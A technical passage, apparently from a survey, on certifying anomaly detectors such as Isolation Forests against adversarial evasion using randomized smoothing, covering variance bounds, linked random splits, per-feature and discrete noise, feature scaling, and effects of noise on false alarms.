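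Sampling avoids the problem because it only estimates p_A. With 10,000 copies, the standard error is at most half a percentage point for any forest. Worst-case results can also overstate the difficulty for real models. Izza and Marques-Silva proved that checking whether a set of feature values is a minimal explanation of a forest's label is hard in general, but their solver usually found explanations for realistically sized forests in a fraction of a second. However, the solver searches for one counterexample at a time, while computing p_A requires adding up the probabilities of all boxes with the top label.

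### Fewer trees or separate feature groups

An operator can make exact calculation possible by using a forest with few trees. Bassan and colleagues show that several such problems can then be solved in polynomial time. For p_A, we can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree and use the leaf-box formula to calculate the probability of each overlap.

Three trees of depth 8 have up to 256³, or about 17 million, combinations of leaves, which is feasible to enumerate. The 100 trees of the example forest have up to about 10²⁴¹, which is not. However, a detector with only three trees is unstable, and many more of its labels would depend on the random seed. If path lengths have a standard deviation of 2 from tree to tree, the mean over three trees has a standard deviation of 1.15, compared with 0.2 for 100 trees.

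Dividing the features into separate groups allows more trees, because Horváth and colleagues' argument requires independence only between groups, so several trees can share features within a group. An operator with ten features could form five pairs and fit 20 trees to each pair. Each pair's 20 trees have at most 5,100 splits, which divide the plane of the two features into at most about 6.5 million rectangles. The program adds up the rectangles' probabilities to get each pair's distribution, then combines the five distributions on a grid, as it does for stumps.

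The five pairs have about 33 million rectangles. Processing them at the illustrative speed of 100 million steps a second takes about 0.33 seconds per record, compared with 0.8 seconds to score 100,000 noisy copies. Groups of three features would be much slower, taking about 11 minutes per record for nine features in three groups with 33 trees per group.

This forest can detect unusual combinations of features within a pair but not across pairs, for the same reason that stumps miss combinations of two features. The operator therefore needs to know in advance which features to pair. These figures are our own estimates, and nobody appears to have tested such a forest.

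### A bound from the mean and variance

For an unrestricted forest, the smoothed path length m and the variance C of the mean path length under noise still give a guaranteed lower bound on p_A. Cantelli's inequality limits how often any random quantity can fall far below its average. For a threshold t below m, it gives

P(mean path length ≤ t) ≤ C / (C + (m − t)²).

To prove the inequality, let g = m − t and let H be the mean path length of a noisy copy. Whenever H is at most t, (m − H + u)² is at least (g + u)² for any positive u. The average of (m − H + u)² is C + u², so the probability that H is at most t is no greater than (C + u²)/(g + u)². This bound is smallest when u = C/g, which gives the inequality.

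For the example point, m = 10, t = 7.55 and C = 1, so the anomaly probability is at most 1/(1 + 2.45²) ≈ 0.143. The top-class probability is therefore at least 0.857, which gives a certified radius of 1.07σ, compared with the vote's true certified radius of 2.45σ. The same mean and variance gave 1.40σ in the previous section, but that radius applies to the detector that averages path lengths.

The bound is loose because it must hold for every distribution with this mean and variance. In the worst case, the path length is exactly 7.55 with probability 0.143 and about 10.41 otherwise. Certifying a radius of 2σ requires the mean to be at least 6.5 standard deviations from the threshold, and certifying 3σ requires about 27, so the method is most useful for modest radii.

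The variance bound is also slow to compute, because the exact variance takes an estimated 26 seconds per record for the example forest. Sampling 100 copies takes 0.0008 seconds and typically certifies a radius of 1.35σ for the example point, with an error rate of 0.1%. The variance bound makes sense only if the operator cannot accept any sampling error.

A faster version replaces the exact variance with an upper bound. The standard deviation of the mean path length cannot exceed the average of the individual trees' standard deviations, which come directly from their leaf probabilities. Computing this bound takes about as long as computing the smoothed path length, and it holds however the trees depend on each other. If each tree has a standard deviation of 2, the upper bound on C is 4, the lower bound on p_A is 0.60 and the radius falls to 0.25σ.

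### Linked random splits for ℓ1 distance

Changing the noise can also make an exact answer possible for an unrestricted forest. Levine and Feizi use random splits to divide each feature's range into intervals, then replace the feature with the midpoint of the interval that contains it. They also developed a deterministic version of this method. Their proof bounds the chance that a change crosses any split by summing the chances for the individual features. This bound holds even when the splits depend on each other, so one random number can determine all of them.

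The operator chooses a fixed offset for each feature. A single random number between 0 and 2λ then sets every split. Each feature's split is the random number plus that feature's offset, wrapping around to 0 when the sum passes 2λ. If feature values lie on a grid of q steps between 0 and 1, only 2λq values of the random number give different results. Running f on all of them gives the top-class probability p_A exactly, and the label stays the same for every change to the input with an ℓ1 norm below 2λ(p_A − 0.5).

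With q = 100 and λ = 1, this takes 200 runs of the forest, or about 0.0016 seconds at the illustrative speed. If 180 of those runs return "normal", the certified ℓ1 radius is 0.8. If the 200 runs were random draws instead, the same 180 votes would give a certified radius of only about 0.6 with α = 0.001.

Using different offsets keeps the features from all losing their information in the same runs. With λ = 1, each feature becomes 0.5 in half of the runs. If all the splits were equal, every feature would become 0.5 in the same half.

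Linking does not work for ordinary additive noise. Levine and Feizi give the example of a detector that checks whether feature 1 exceeds feature 2 by more than 0.4. Adding the same random number to both features never changes their difference, so the label is always positive at (0.8, 0.2) and always negative at (0.6, 0.4), although the ℓ1 distance between the points is only 0.4. With independent uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5, the probability of a positive label could change by at most 0.4. The same example rules out linked Gaussian noise for ℓ2 certificates.

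To use the method with a forest, the operator scales each feature to its training range and moves any value outside the range to the nearest end. This does not change the forest's label because no split lies outside the training range. Rounding to the grid, however, can add up to 1/q to the change in each altered feature. If an attacker can alter ten features, the certified radius for unrounded records falls by up to 0.1 with q = 100, or 0.01 with q = 1,000.

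The main drawback is weaker detection, because midpoints pull extreme values towards the centre. With λ = 1, a feature at the top of its range becomes 0.5 half the time and is otherwise spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Suppose the forest flags an anomaly only when that feature exceeds 0.9. Then only 10% of the runs return "anomaly", and the smoothed detector misses it. With λ = 0.1, the splits repeat every 0.2 and the feature always stays at 0.9 or above, so the detector can still find the anomaly. But the certified radius cannot exceed λ, so it is at most 0.1.

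Levine and Feizi found a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10 photographs, even though they trained their networks on noisy images. Their best network for an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 certified 72.3% of images correctly and classified 81.5% of unaltered images correctly. For a radius of 4.0, their best network certified 36.5% and classified 55.0% correctly, while the best network with independent uniform noise certified 27.1%. At the highest noise level, the deterministic method took 0.41 seconds per image, compared with 13.44 seconds for 100,000 random samples.

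## Noise types, feature scales and categorical features

Levine and Feizi's method scales every feature to its training range before adding noise. Gaussian smoothing also needs a scale for each feature, because the same σ can be negligible in one feature and overwhelming in another.

The forest itself does not need scaled features, because it draws each split value from within the feature's own range. If an operator switches a duration from seconds to milliseconds, the split values also grow by a factor of 1,000 and, with the same random seed, every record follows the same path.

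The certified region depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose each record holds a number of bytes and a duration, and the certified radius is 2 in raw units. With durations in seconds, the certificate covers a change of up to 2 bytes or 2 seconds. With durations in milliseconds, it covers up to 2 bytes or 2 milliseconds, so a radius can't be interpreted without knowing the scaling.

Operators commonly divide each feature by its range or standard deviation, but outliers in the training data can distort both. Suppose most network flows carry fewer than 100,000 bytes and one carries 10 million. After scaling by the range, noise with σ = 0.1 has a standard deviation of a million bytes, at least ten times the size of most flows.

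For such features, an operator can take the logarithm, add the noise, convert back and run the forest on the result. The theorem still holds because the conversion counts as part of the base detector. With σ = 0.5 on the natural logarithm, the example point's radius of 2.45σ covers changes that multiply or divide the number of bytes by up to about 3.4.

### A separate noise level for each feature

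*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (Hong and Hong, 2022) proves a version of the Gaussian theorem in which each feature i has its own noise level σᵢ. It certifies a ball whose radius is the smallest σᵢ times Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Rescaling gives a larger region. If we divide every feature by its σᵢ, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the original theorem applies. In the original units, the label stays the same for every change with

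Σᵢ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² < Φ⁻¹(p_A)².

This region is an ellipsoid that extends furthest along the features with the most noise. Suppose σ is 10,000 for bytes and 0.5 for seconds, and Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.45. The certificate then covers a change of up to 24,500 bytes alone or about 1.2 seconds alone. It covers a change in both features if the two changes, each divided by its σ and squared, sum to less than 2.45² ≈ 6.00. A change of 15,000 bytes and 0.8 seconds is covered, because 1.5² + 1.6² = 4.81, but a change of 20,000 bytes and 1 second is not, because 2² + 2² = 8. The largest ball inside the ellipsoid has a radius of only 0.5 × 2.45 ≈ 1.2 in raw units, so it covers a change of just over one byte.

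The noise levels can reflect how easily the attacker can change each feature. If padding a flow with 10,000 bytes is about as easy as delaying it by half a second, the levels above make the ellipsoid a limit on the attacker's total effort. A feature that the attacker cannot change can have σᵢ = 0, but the certificate then holds only if that feature stays the same.

The operator has to fix the noise levels before seeing the record. Hong and Hong instead train a neural network that sets the noise for each image. They report that the radius at which 20% of CIFAR-10 images are certified correctly rose from 1.10 to 2.96. But their theorem requires the same noise at x and at x + δ, and an attacker who alters the image can also change the noise the network sets. The reported radii therefore do not guarantee that the label stays the same when the system recomputes the noise for the altered image.

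### Uniform noise and ℓ1 distance

Uniform noise between −λ and λ in every feature gives a certified ℓ1 radius of

2λ(p_A − 1/2),

as Lee and colleagues prove. The noisy copies of x fill a cube with sides of length 2λ, and those of x + δ fill an identical cube shifted by δ. Every point in a cube is equally likely, so the top label loses the most if it occupies all of the first cube that lies outside the second. That part has a share of at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), and the majority survives as long as this is less than p_A − 1/2.

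With λ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.993, uniform noise gives an ℓ1 radius of 0.493. This radius cannot exceed λ, even when p_A is 1. The ℓ2 radius from Gaussian noise is also a valid ℓ1 radius, because the ℓ1 norm of a change is never smaller than its ℓ2 norm. For the same standard deviation and p_A, the uniform radius is larger when p_A is below about 0.93, and the Gaussian radius is larger above that. In practice, the two kinds of noise will usually give a forest different values of p_A.

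Very wide uniform noise suits trained stumps better than an Isolation Forest. With λ = 2 and pixel values between 0 and 1, all the stumps trained by Horváth and colleagues had splits below −1 or above 1.9. Noisy copies of a pixel at one end of the range almost never cross such a split, while copies of a pixel at the other end sometimes do. With λ = 8, their method certified about 87% of the handwritten 1s and 5s at an ℓ1 radius of 4. An Isolation Forest draws every split inside the training range, so wide noise sends copies of every record to both sides of the split.

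### Small changes to every feature

For small changes to every feature, the simplest ℓ∞ certificate divides the Gaussian radius by √d, where d is the number of features.

Lee and colleagues also derive an ℓ∞ radius for uniform noise:

2λ(1 − (1.5 − p_A)^(1/d)).

Here the worst attack moves every feature by r, so the two cubes overlap in a fraction (1 − r/(2λ))^d of their volume. The table compares the two certificates for p_A = 0.993, with λ chosen so that both kinds of noise have standard deviation σ.

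| Features | ℓ∞ radius, Gaussian noise | ℓ∞ radius, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45σ | 1.71σ |
| 10 | 0.77σ | 0.23σ |
| 100 | 0.245σ | 0.023σ |

The uniform radius shrinks almost in proportion to the number of features, faster than the Gaussian radius, which shrinks with the square root of that number. With σ = 0.2 and 100 features, even the Gaussian certificate covers a change of only 0.049 in each feature.

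### Discrete noise for binary and categorical features

Gaussian noise makes little sense for a categorical feature such as network protocol, because the category codes have no natural order or distance. Lee and colleagues instead use noise that keeps each value with probability κ and otherwise replaces it with one of the other possible values, chosen uniformly. The resulting certificate is an ℓ0 radius, the number of features an attacker can change without changing the prediction.

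To derive it, we compare x with a record x′ that differs from it in r features. Suppose a noisy record z differs from x in u of the d features and from x′ in v. If the noise keeps each feature's value with probability κ and changes it to each other value with probability β, then z comes from x with probability κ^(d−u)β^u and from x′ with probability κ^(d−v)β^v. The likelihood ratio is therefore (κ/β)^(v−u). All noisy records with the same u and v have the same ratio, and together they form one likelihood-ratio region.

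The rest follows the half-space proof. The worst-case detector gives the top label to the regions with the highest ratios first, since those are most likely under x relative to x′. It adds regions until their total probability under x reaches p_A, taking only part of the last region if necessary. If these regions have a total probability above one half under x′, no change of r features can alter the smoothed label.

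For binary features and κ = 0.8, changing one feature creates two regions. One has probability 0.8 under x and 0.2 under x′, and the other has the reverse. With p_A = 0.95, the worst-case detector returns the label on the whole first region and on a part of the second that has probability 0.15 under x. The label's probability under x′ is then 0.2 + 0.15 × 4 = 0.8. This is above 0.5, so the label is certified against any change to one feature.

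Gaussian noise followed by rounding to 0 or 1 can produce exactly the same noisy records. For κ = 0.8, this takes σ ≈ 0.594. By our own calculation, the Gaussian certificate still requires a higher p_A.

| Features changed | p_A needed, discrete certificate | p_A needed, Gaussian certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.954 |
| 2 | 0.969 | 0.991 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.9996 |

The Gaussian bound must allow for detectors that treat noisy values of 0.6 and 1.4 differently, but a detector that rounds first treats both as 1. The discrete bound takes the worst case over a smaller set of detectors, so it is always at least as tight. For the same network on black-and-white digits, Lee and colleagues obtained an average certified radius of 3.46 pixels with the discrete certificate and 1.80 with the Gaussian one.

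Features with many categories need more noise. For a feature with 42 possible values and κ = 0.8, certifying one change requires a p_A of 0.997, because the attacker's new value rarely appears among the noisy copies of the original input. With κ = 0.3, a p_A of 0.783 is enough, but only 30% of the copies keep the true category.

Many forests receive a category as binary columns, one for each possible value. The operator should add noise to the category before creating those columns. Otherwise, a noisy record could belong to two categories at once, and a single change of category would count as two changed features.

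### Numerical and categorical features together

Horváth and colleagues add noise only to the numerical features and take the worst case over the categorical ones. Each categorical feature has its own stump with one output per category. The method calculates how far changing each categorical feature could move the ensemble's sum in the attacker's favour, and adds up the r₀ largest effects. It shifts the exact distribution from the dynamic programme by that total and then computes p_A. The certificate covers changes to up to r₀ categorical features combined with a change to the numerical features within an ℓ2 radius.

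They tested this on Adult, a set of US census records with eight categorical and six numerical features, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They divided the numerical features by their standard deviations and used σ = 0.25. The table shows balanced certified accuracy, which is the average of the certified accuracies for the two income groups.

| ℓ2 radius | Numerical features only | All features, no category changed | One changed | Two changed | Three changed |
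|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9% | 77.5% | 66.0% | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| 0.25 | 65.7% | 73.9% | 61.7% | 46.2% | 31.4% |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 68.1% | 53.9% | 37.5% | 24.1% |
| 1.0 | 14.5% | 48.7% | 34.3% | 21.5% | 10.3% |
| 1.5 | 5.1% | 35.2% | 21.8% | 13.4% | 5.7% |

Including the categories helps at larger radii, even when the attacker can change two of them, because the remaining categories add information that the noise does not disturb. But a detector that gave every record the same label would score 50% at every radius. Compared with that baseline, the certificates are useful for small numerical changes and at most one changed category.

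The method does not apply directly to a forest whose trees share features. There, the effect of changing a category depends on the noisy numerical features and on the other categories, so the separate effects are no longer additive. The exact distribution is not available either.

The idea of combining noise with a worst case still applies. An operator can fix each permitted set of categories in turn, run CERTIFY on the numerical features and keep the smallest radius, provided every run returns the same label. With Adult's categories, a record has 94 neighbours that differ in one category and 3,296 that differ in two. At the illustrative speed, with 10,000 noisy copies for each set, certifying against one change takes about 8 seconds, and against two changes about 4.5 minutes. Each run can use the full error allowance α, because the smallest radius is too large only if the run for the least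 robust set overestimates that set's radius.

A faster method needs only one run. To certify "normal", it follows every branch at each categorical split and keeps the shortest path length in each tree. A noisy copy counts as normal only if the mean of these lengths is above the threshold. The certificate holds for changes to any number of categorical features, but it will often be very conservative. Both methods are our own adaptations, and nobody appears to have tested them on an Isolation Forest.

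### Counts, clipping and derived features

Adding noise can produce impossible records, such as a flow with 3.7 packets or −2 packets. The operator can round the value or clip it to the permitted range before running the forest. As with the logarithm, these steps become part of the base detector, so the guarantee still holds. Redrawing the noise until the value is valid would invalidate the guarantee, because the noise distribution would then depend on the record.

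A small certified radius can be too small to cover any possible change to an integer feature. For example, a radius of 0.9 packets doesn't cover adding or removing even one packet. With σ = 2 packets, the example point's radius of 2.45σ is 4.9 packets, which covers up to four added or removed packets.

Features computed from one another cause a different problem, since one action by the attacker changes several of them. Suppose a flow has 10 packets and 10,000 bytes, and the forest also uses the mean packet size of 1,000 bytes. Adding four packets of 100 bytes changes the three features by 4, 400 and −257. If the noise levels are 2 packets, 1,000 bytes and 100 bytes, dividing each change by its noise level gives a vector of length 3.28, which is outside a radius of 2.45.

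The operator can instead add noise only to the packet and byte counts, then recompute the mean from the noisy values. The attacker's change then has length 2.04, so the same p_A would certify it. This also keeps the noisy records consistent, whereas independent noise on all three features produces flows whose mean does not match their totals.

### Noise on the features an attacker controls

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies these ideas to network traffic. Two 8-billion-parameter language models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, read a flow's features as text and name the type of attack. Li adds Gaussian noise only to features that an attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes, ports and header flags. The certificate covers only changes to those features.

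In the headline result, on the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset with σ = 0.25, Llama 3's certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 was 76% with noise on the controllable features only, compared with 4% with noise on every feature. But Li had trained the model with noise on the controllable features only, which put noise on every feature at a disadvantage. The next table compares models trained and certified with the same kind of noise, using four noisy copies of each training record.

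| Dataset | Controllable features | Noise on those features (Llama 3, Qwen3) | Noise on all features (Llama 3, Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 61%, 74% | 45%, 68% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 88%, 100% | 99%, 99% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 76%, 69% | 58%, 52% |

Restricting the noise still usually helps, but by much less. With two noisy copies per training record, restricting the noise did far worse on RT-IoT2022, at 4% and 10% compared with 67% and 60%. Training the models to tolerate the noise therefore mattered at least as much as choosing the right features.

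Li also tested two supervised tree ensembles, XGBoost and LightGBM, without training them on noisy data. Restricting the noise raised certified accuracy in three of the six comparisons and lowered it in the other three. XGBoost's certified accuracy rose from 3% to 74% on RT-IoT2022 but fell from 73% to 53% on CIC-IDS-2018. These are the closest results to a test on an Isolation Forest, and they don't suggest a consistent benefit.

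Protecting against an attacker who can move every controllable feature by 0.05 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 times the square root of the number of those features, or 0.187 to 0.260. Between 55% and 100% of the test records reached this radius, depending on the model and dataset (with the larger training set used for RT-IoT2022). Li calls a direct ℓ∞ certificate for uniform noise an open problem, although the formula of Lee and colleagues already provides one. That formula would not help here, because with 14 features and the highest p_A that Li's 200 noisy copies can establish, it gives a radius of 0.038, compared with 0.122 from the Gaussian conversion.

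The certificates also cover fewer changes than the list of controllable features suggests. Flipping a header flag between 0 and 1 is a change of 1, but with σ = 0.25 and 200 copies the radius cannot exceed 0.46, so no certificate with these settings covers even one flipped flag. The paper describes two scalings, by standard deviation and by range, so it is unclear how many packets or bytes a radius of 0.05 represents.

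Features that the attacker influences only indirectly, such as a flow's overall data rate, receive no noise. The attacker can still change that rate by adding packets, and the certificate does not cover the resulting record. This gap is serious for a forest because a tiny change in a feature without noise can move every noisy copy of the record across the same split.

### Attacks that do not fit a distance ball

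Some real attacks are too large for any useful radius to cover. Zaro's search against an Isolation Forest typically changed a feature fivefold, or by 1.61 on a natural-log scale. Covering one such change with a radius of 2.45σ requires σ ≈ 0.66. Covering a fivefold change to all 42 controllable features requires σ ≈ 4.3, and noise at that level typically multiplies or divides each feature by about 70. A forest is unlikely to keep a p_A of 0.993 under that much noise.

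A ball also has the wrong shape for many attacks. An attacker can pad a flow with as many bytes as they like but cannot remove the bytes that carry the attack. A guarantee over a ball covers only a limited amount of padding, which may take the attacker almost no effort to add, and part of it covers reductions that the attacker cannot make.

An operator can treat a feature that an attacker can increase by padding, such as the number of bytes, like a categorical feature and assume the worst case. At each split on the number of bytes, every tree follows all the branches the record could reach with padding. It keeps the longest path when certifying "anomaly" and the shortest when certifying "normal". The other features receive noise as usual. The certificate then covers unlimited padding, but if most trees split on the number of bytes, few records will keep their label under this assumption.

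## How noise changes what the detector finds

The noise added to produce a certificate also changes which records the detector flags. Image classifiers remain fairly accurate under noise, because a noisy photograph of a dog still shows a dog. But an anomaly detector flags records slightly outside the usual pattern, and noise pushes normal records away from that pattern. Noise can also move an anomaly into a region full of normal records.

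### Why normal records begin to look anomalous

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d features moves a record by about σ√d, which is 1.4σ with 2 features and 7.1σ with 50. The certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) has no √d factor. With 50 features, the example point's radius is 2.45σ, so the forest has to tolerate random movements that are typically almost three times as long as the largest change the certificate covers.

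A simple example shows how smoothing affects false alarms. Suppose the features of normal records are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A detector flags any record whose distance from the centre exceeds a threshold, set so that it flags 1% of normal records. We then smooth this detector by majority vote without changing the threshold.

| | 2 features | 50 features |
|---|---|---|
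| Typical distance of a normal record from the centre | 1.41 | 7.07 |
| Alarm threshold | 3.03 | 8.73 |
| Typical distance after adding noise with σ = 1 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| False alarms without noise | 1% | 1% |
| False alarms after smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 1.1% | 9% |
| False alarms after smoothing, σ = 1 | 1.7% | 99.7% |

With 50 features, nearly all normal records lie at about the same distance from the centre, so the noise carries them past the threshold together.

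We expect a similar effect in an Isolation Forest, although it does not measure distance. A subsample of 256 of these records spans roughly −2.8 to 2.8 in each feature. With 50 features, a normal record lies outside that range in about 0.2 features on average, while a noisy copy with σ = 1 does so in about 2.3. Trees that split on those features tend to give the copy a short path. With 2 features, a noisy copy lies outside the range in only 0.09 features on average.

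In a time-series experiment, detection got worse as the input window got longer. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2025) smoothed neural detectors that read sliding windows of sensor data in *Fortifying Time Series*. They varied the window length on a dataset of server measurements with 25 channels, keeping σ at 0.5. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct.

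| Time steps in the window | Values in the window | F1 without smoothing | F1 with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 0.571 | 0.671 |
| 50 | 1,250 | 0.675 | 0.624 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 0.656 | 0.447 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 0.681 | 0.440 |

Longer windows mostly help the original detector, but the smoothed one loses a third of its score. Window length also changes what the detector learns, so the noise may not explain the whole drop.

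### How noise hides anomalies between clusters

Suppose normal records form two clusters in one feature, centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A record at 0 is an obvious anomaly. Noise widens both clusters and fills the gap between them. The table compares the density of noisy normal records at 0 with their density at a cluster centre.

| Noise level σ | Density at 0, relative to a cluster centre |
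|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 108% |

At σ = 2, the anomaly lies where the noisy records are densest, so a forest fitted to those records would be unlikely to isolate it in a few splits.

These ratios are the same with 2 or 50 features if the two clusters differ only in this feature. The other features therefore don't help detect an anomaly that is unusual in only one, and the extra noise makes false alarms more likely. Extra features help when the anomaly is unusual in them too. With σ = 2 and clusters centred at −2 and 2 in every feature, the ratio falls from 108% to 76% with two features and to about one in ten billion with 50. A forest could use only part of that advantage, because each path checks at most eight features.

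### Training on clean data and on noisy data

Horváth and colleagues tested how much training with noise improves a detector. They trained decision stumps on breast cancer records in three ways and smoothed all of them with σ = 1. The features ranged from 0 to 1, so the noise's standard deviation equalled the range of a feature.

| Training data | Correct at radius 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
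|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean records | 26.3% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| records with random noise added | 99.3% | 95.6% | 75.2% | 8.8% |
| exact noise distribution | 100.0% | 97.1% | 86.1% | 30.7% |

The stumps trained on clean data did worse than random guessing. Horváth and colleagues describe this as mode collapse, meaning that the ensemble gave almost every record the same label. That also explains why its certified accuracy hardly falls as the radius grows, since perturbing a record can't change a constant label.

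Li found a similar pattern in language models that classify network traffic, where training on noisy copies raised certified accuracy from 14–57% to 68–100%.

These results suggest fitting an Isolation Forest to noisy copies of its training data, but they come from supervised stumps, which use class labels to choose their splits and leaf values. An Isolation Forest has no labels, so fitting it to noisy data can only change where its splits fall and how many training points reach each leaf. The stumps also used a fixed decision threshold of 0.5. Moving that threshold might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, and a forest's operator can easily adjust the forest's threshold.

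In *BARS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) retrained CADE, a neural detector that raises an alarm when traffic belongs to none of the classes it knows. Adding noisy copies of benign traffic to the training data reduced the false alarm rate from 3.50% to 2.66% with ordinary Gaussian noise, and to 1.90% with noise shaped for each feature. The detector missed no attacks of the new class before or after retraining. However, ordinary noise halved the false alarm rate for one known class but more than doubled it for another, from 1.10% to 2.30%.

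### Refitting the forest and resetting its threshold

Resetting the threshold is enough to correct the distance detector. With 50 features and σ = 1, raising the threshold from 8.73 to 11.19 brings the smoothed false-alarm rate back to 1%. The smoothed detector still ranks records by their distance from the centre, so it flags the same records as the original. A typical normal record then has a certified radius of about 1.40, close to its true distance of 1.66 from the boundary.

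A forest fitted to clean data has no splits beyond the range of that data, so it cannot distinguish a noisy normal record just outside the range from an anomaly much further out. Fitting the forest to noisy records spreads the splits over the range that the noisy copies will occupy.

A possible procedure is:

1. Scale the features and choose several candidate values of σ.
2. For each σ, add fresh noise to the training records and fit a forest to the results. Each tree can have its own noise draws, so that no single draw affects the whole forest.
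3. Take a separate set of normal records. Draw noisy copies of each one and find the median of their mean path lengths.
4. Set the path-length threshold so that the desired share of these medians falls at or below it.
5. Measure detection and certified radii on known anomalies, choose σ, and check the result on data not used in any earlier step.

Step 4 uses the median because, except in ties, the majority vote is "anomaly" when the median path length is at or below the threshold. With 10,000 records and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold goes between the 100th and 101st smallest medians. The resulting rate has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for 1,000 records. An operator could instead keep the path-length threshold and adjust q, the alarm threshold on a(x).

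The reset is still necessary after refitting. Suppose the refitted forest flags 1% of noisy copies of normal records. The average a(x) over normal records is then 1%, so at most 2% of them can have an a(x) of one half or more. This limits the smoothed detector's false-alarm rate to 2%, but the actual rate can be far lower, which makes the detector needlessly strict. The distance detector with 50 features and σ = 1 shows how large the difference can be:

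| How the operator sets the threshold | Threshold | False alarms after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of clean normal records exceed it | 8.73 | 99.7% |
| 1% of noisy normal copies exceed it | 12.34 | below 0.01% |
| the smoothed detector flags 1% of normal records | 11.19 | 1% |

Refitting cannot recover an anomaly in a gap that the noise has filled, so step 5 should include anomalies between clusters as well as extreme ones. Testing only on extreme anomalies can make a large σ look harmless. An operator without any known anomalies can still set the threshold but cannot measure how many more anomalies the detector misses because of the noise. In that case, the safest choice is the smallest σ that can provide the required radius.

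### Which records need a certificate

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an anomaly to make it look normal. The relevant certificate guarantees that an anomaly the detector catches will keep its label within the certified radius. A certificate for a normal record mainly protects against the opposite attack, in which someone alters normal records to cause false alarms.

When testing a detector, the operator has the original anomalies and can certify them directly. In use, the detector receives only the altered record. If it labels that record "normal" with a large enough radius, it would not have flagged any nearby record as an anomaly.

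An operator can raise an alarm when a record is labelled normal but has a small radius. Wang and colleagues tested this on a supervised traffic classifier. Their attack altered botnet traffic to look benign, changing each feature by at most 0.4, and they flagged any record whose radius was below a preset value. The rule found 83.8% of the altered records with ordinary Gaussian noise and all of them with shaped noise. The share of alarms that were correct rose from 68.6% with Gaussian noise to 94.6% with shaped noise.

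For a forest, this rule is the same as lowering the alarm threshold q. For example, requiring a radius of at least 1.28σ for every normal label has the same effect as setting q to 0.1.

Averages over a whole dataset can hide poor protection for anomalies. Liu and colleagues tested the detector COUTA on credit card data in which 0.17% of the records were anomalies. Smoothing gave 99.86% of the inputs a certified radius above zero, but the F1 score fell from 0.192 to 0.003 and the AUC from 0.900 to 0.300, which is worse than guessing. A detector that labelled every record normal would give every input a certified radius above zero but find no fraud.

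### Certified detectors for images

*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* presents a detector called AdvRAD, which learns from photographs of defect-free products. It adds noise to a photograph, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and compares the result with the original. The model tends to repair defects in the process, so a large difference indicates an anomaly.

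Denoising the input before passing it to a separate detector can erase anomalies, a problem this design avoids. On photographs of toothbrushes, the separate detector's AUC was 95.0% after weak denoising but only 47.5% after strong denoising, which erased the defects. A denoiser placed in front of an Isolation Forest could have the same effect.

The paper also introduces certified AUC, the area under the curve of true-positive and false-positive rates that hold under any change up to a given length. It calculates these rates from the certified radii at each alarm threshold. The table shows certified AUC for four products, by the ℓ2 length of the change.

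| Product | σ | No change | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.125 | 99.9% | 97.8% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Bottle | 0.25 | 66.5% | 47.3% | 28.8% | 12.4% |
| Grid | 0.125 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Grid | 0.25 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Toothbrush | 0.125 | 100% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 0% |
| Toothbrush | 0.25 | 100% | 99.4% | 98.1% | 91.7% |
| Wood | 0.125 | 98.3% | 94.0% | 84.8% | 0% |
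| Wood | 0.25 | 96.0% | 88.6% | 79.2% | 66.7% |

Doubling σ barely affects detection on the grid but ruins it on the bottle, even without an attack. According to the paper, the noise level cannot be very high because the noise may cover the features that make an image anomalous. The bottle results support this and show that a σ suited to one kind of data can fail on another.

The zeros have a different cause, probably the small number of noisy copies. With 100 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 1.5σ, and the results drop to zero at 1.6σ for both σ = 0.125 (a radius of 0.2) and σ = 0.0625 (a radius of 0.1). Using more copies would probably replace the zeros with useful values.

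Certified AUC is convenient when the operator has not chosen a threshold. But it measures performance against attackers who hide anomalies and cause false alarms at the same time, so it understates how well a detector resists evasion alone. It also averages over thresholds that produce far too many false alarms for practical use.

### Certified detectors for time series

Liu and colleagues certify robustness against changes measured by dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that allows one series to stretch or shift in time to match another. A short delay can produce a large Euclidean distance but a small DTW distance. Their method makes 1,000 noisy copies of a window, denoises them and takes their median anomaly score. Percentile smoothing then gives a Euclidean radius r, which they convert into a DTW radius.

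The conversion uses an envelope around the series, formed by the highest and lowest values within a few time steps of each point. A change that stays inside the envelope might have a DTW distance close to zero. At each time step, the slack is the largest change that stays inside the envelope, and R is the Euclidean length of all the slacks together. If r is no greater than R, the DTW radius is zero. Otherwise, the published formula is

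√(M² + r² − R²) − M,

where M is the largest slack.

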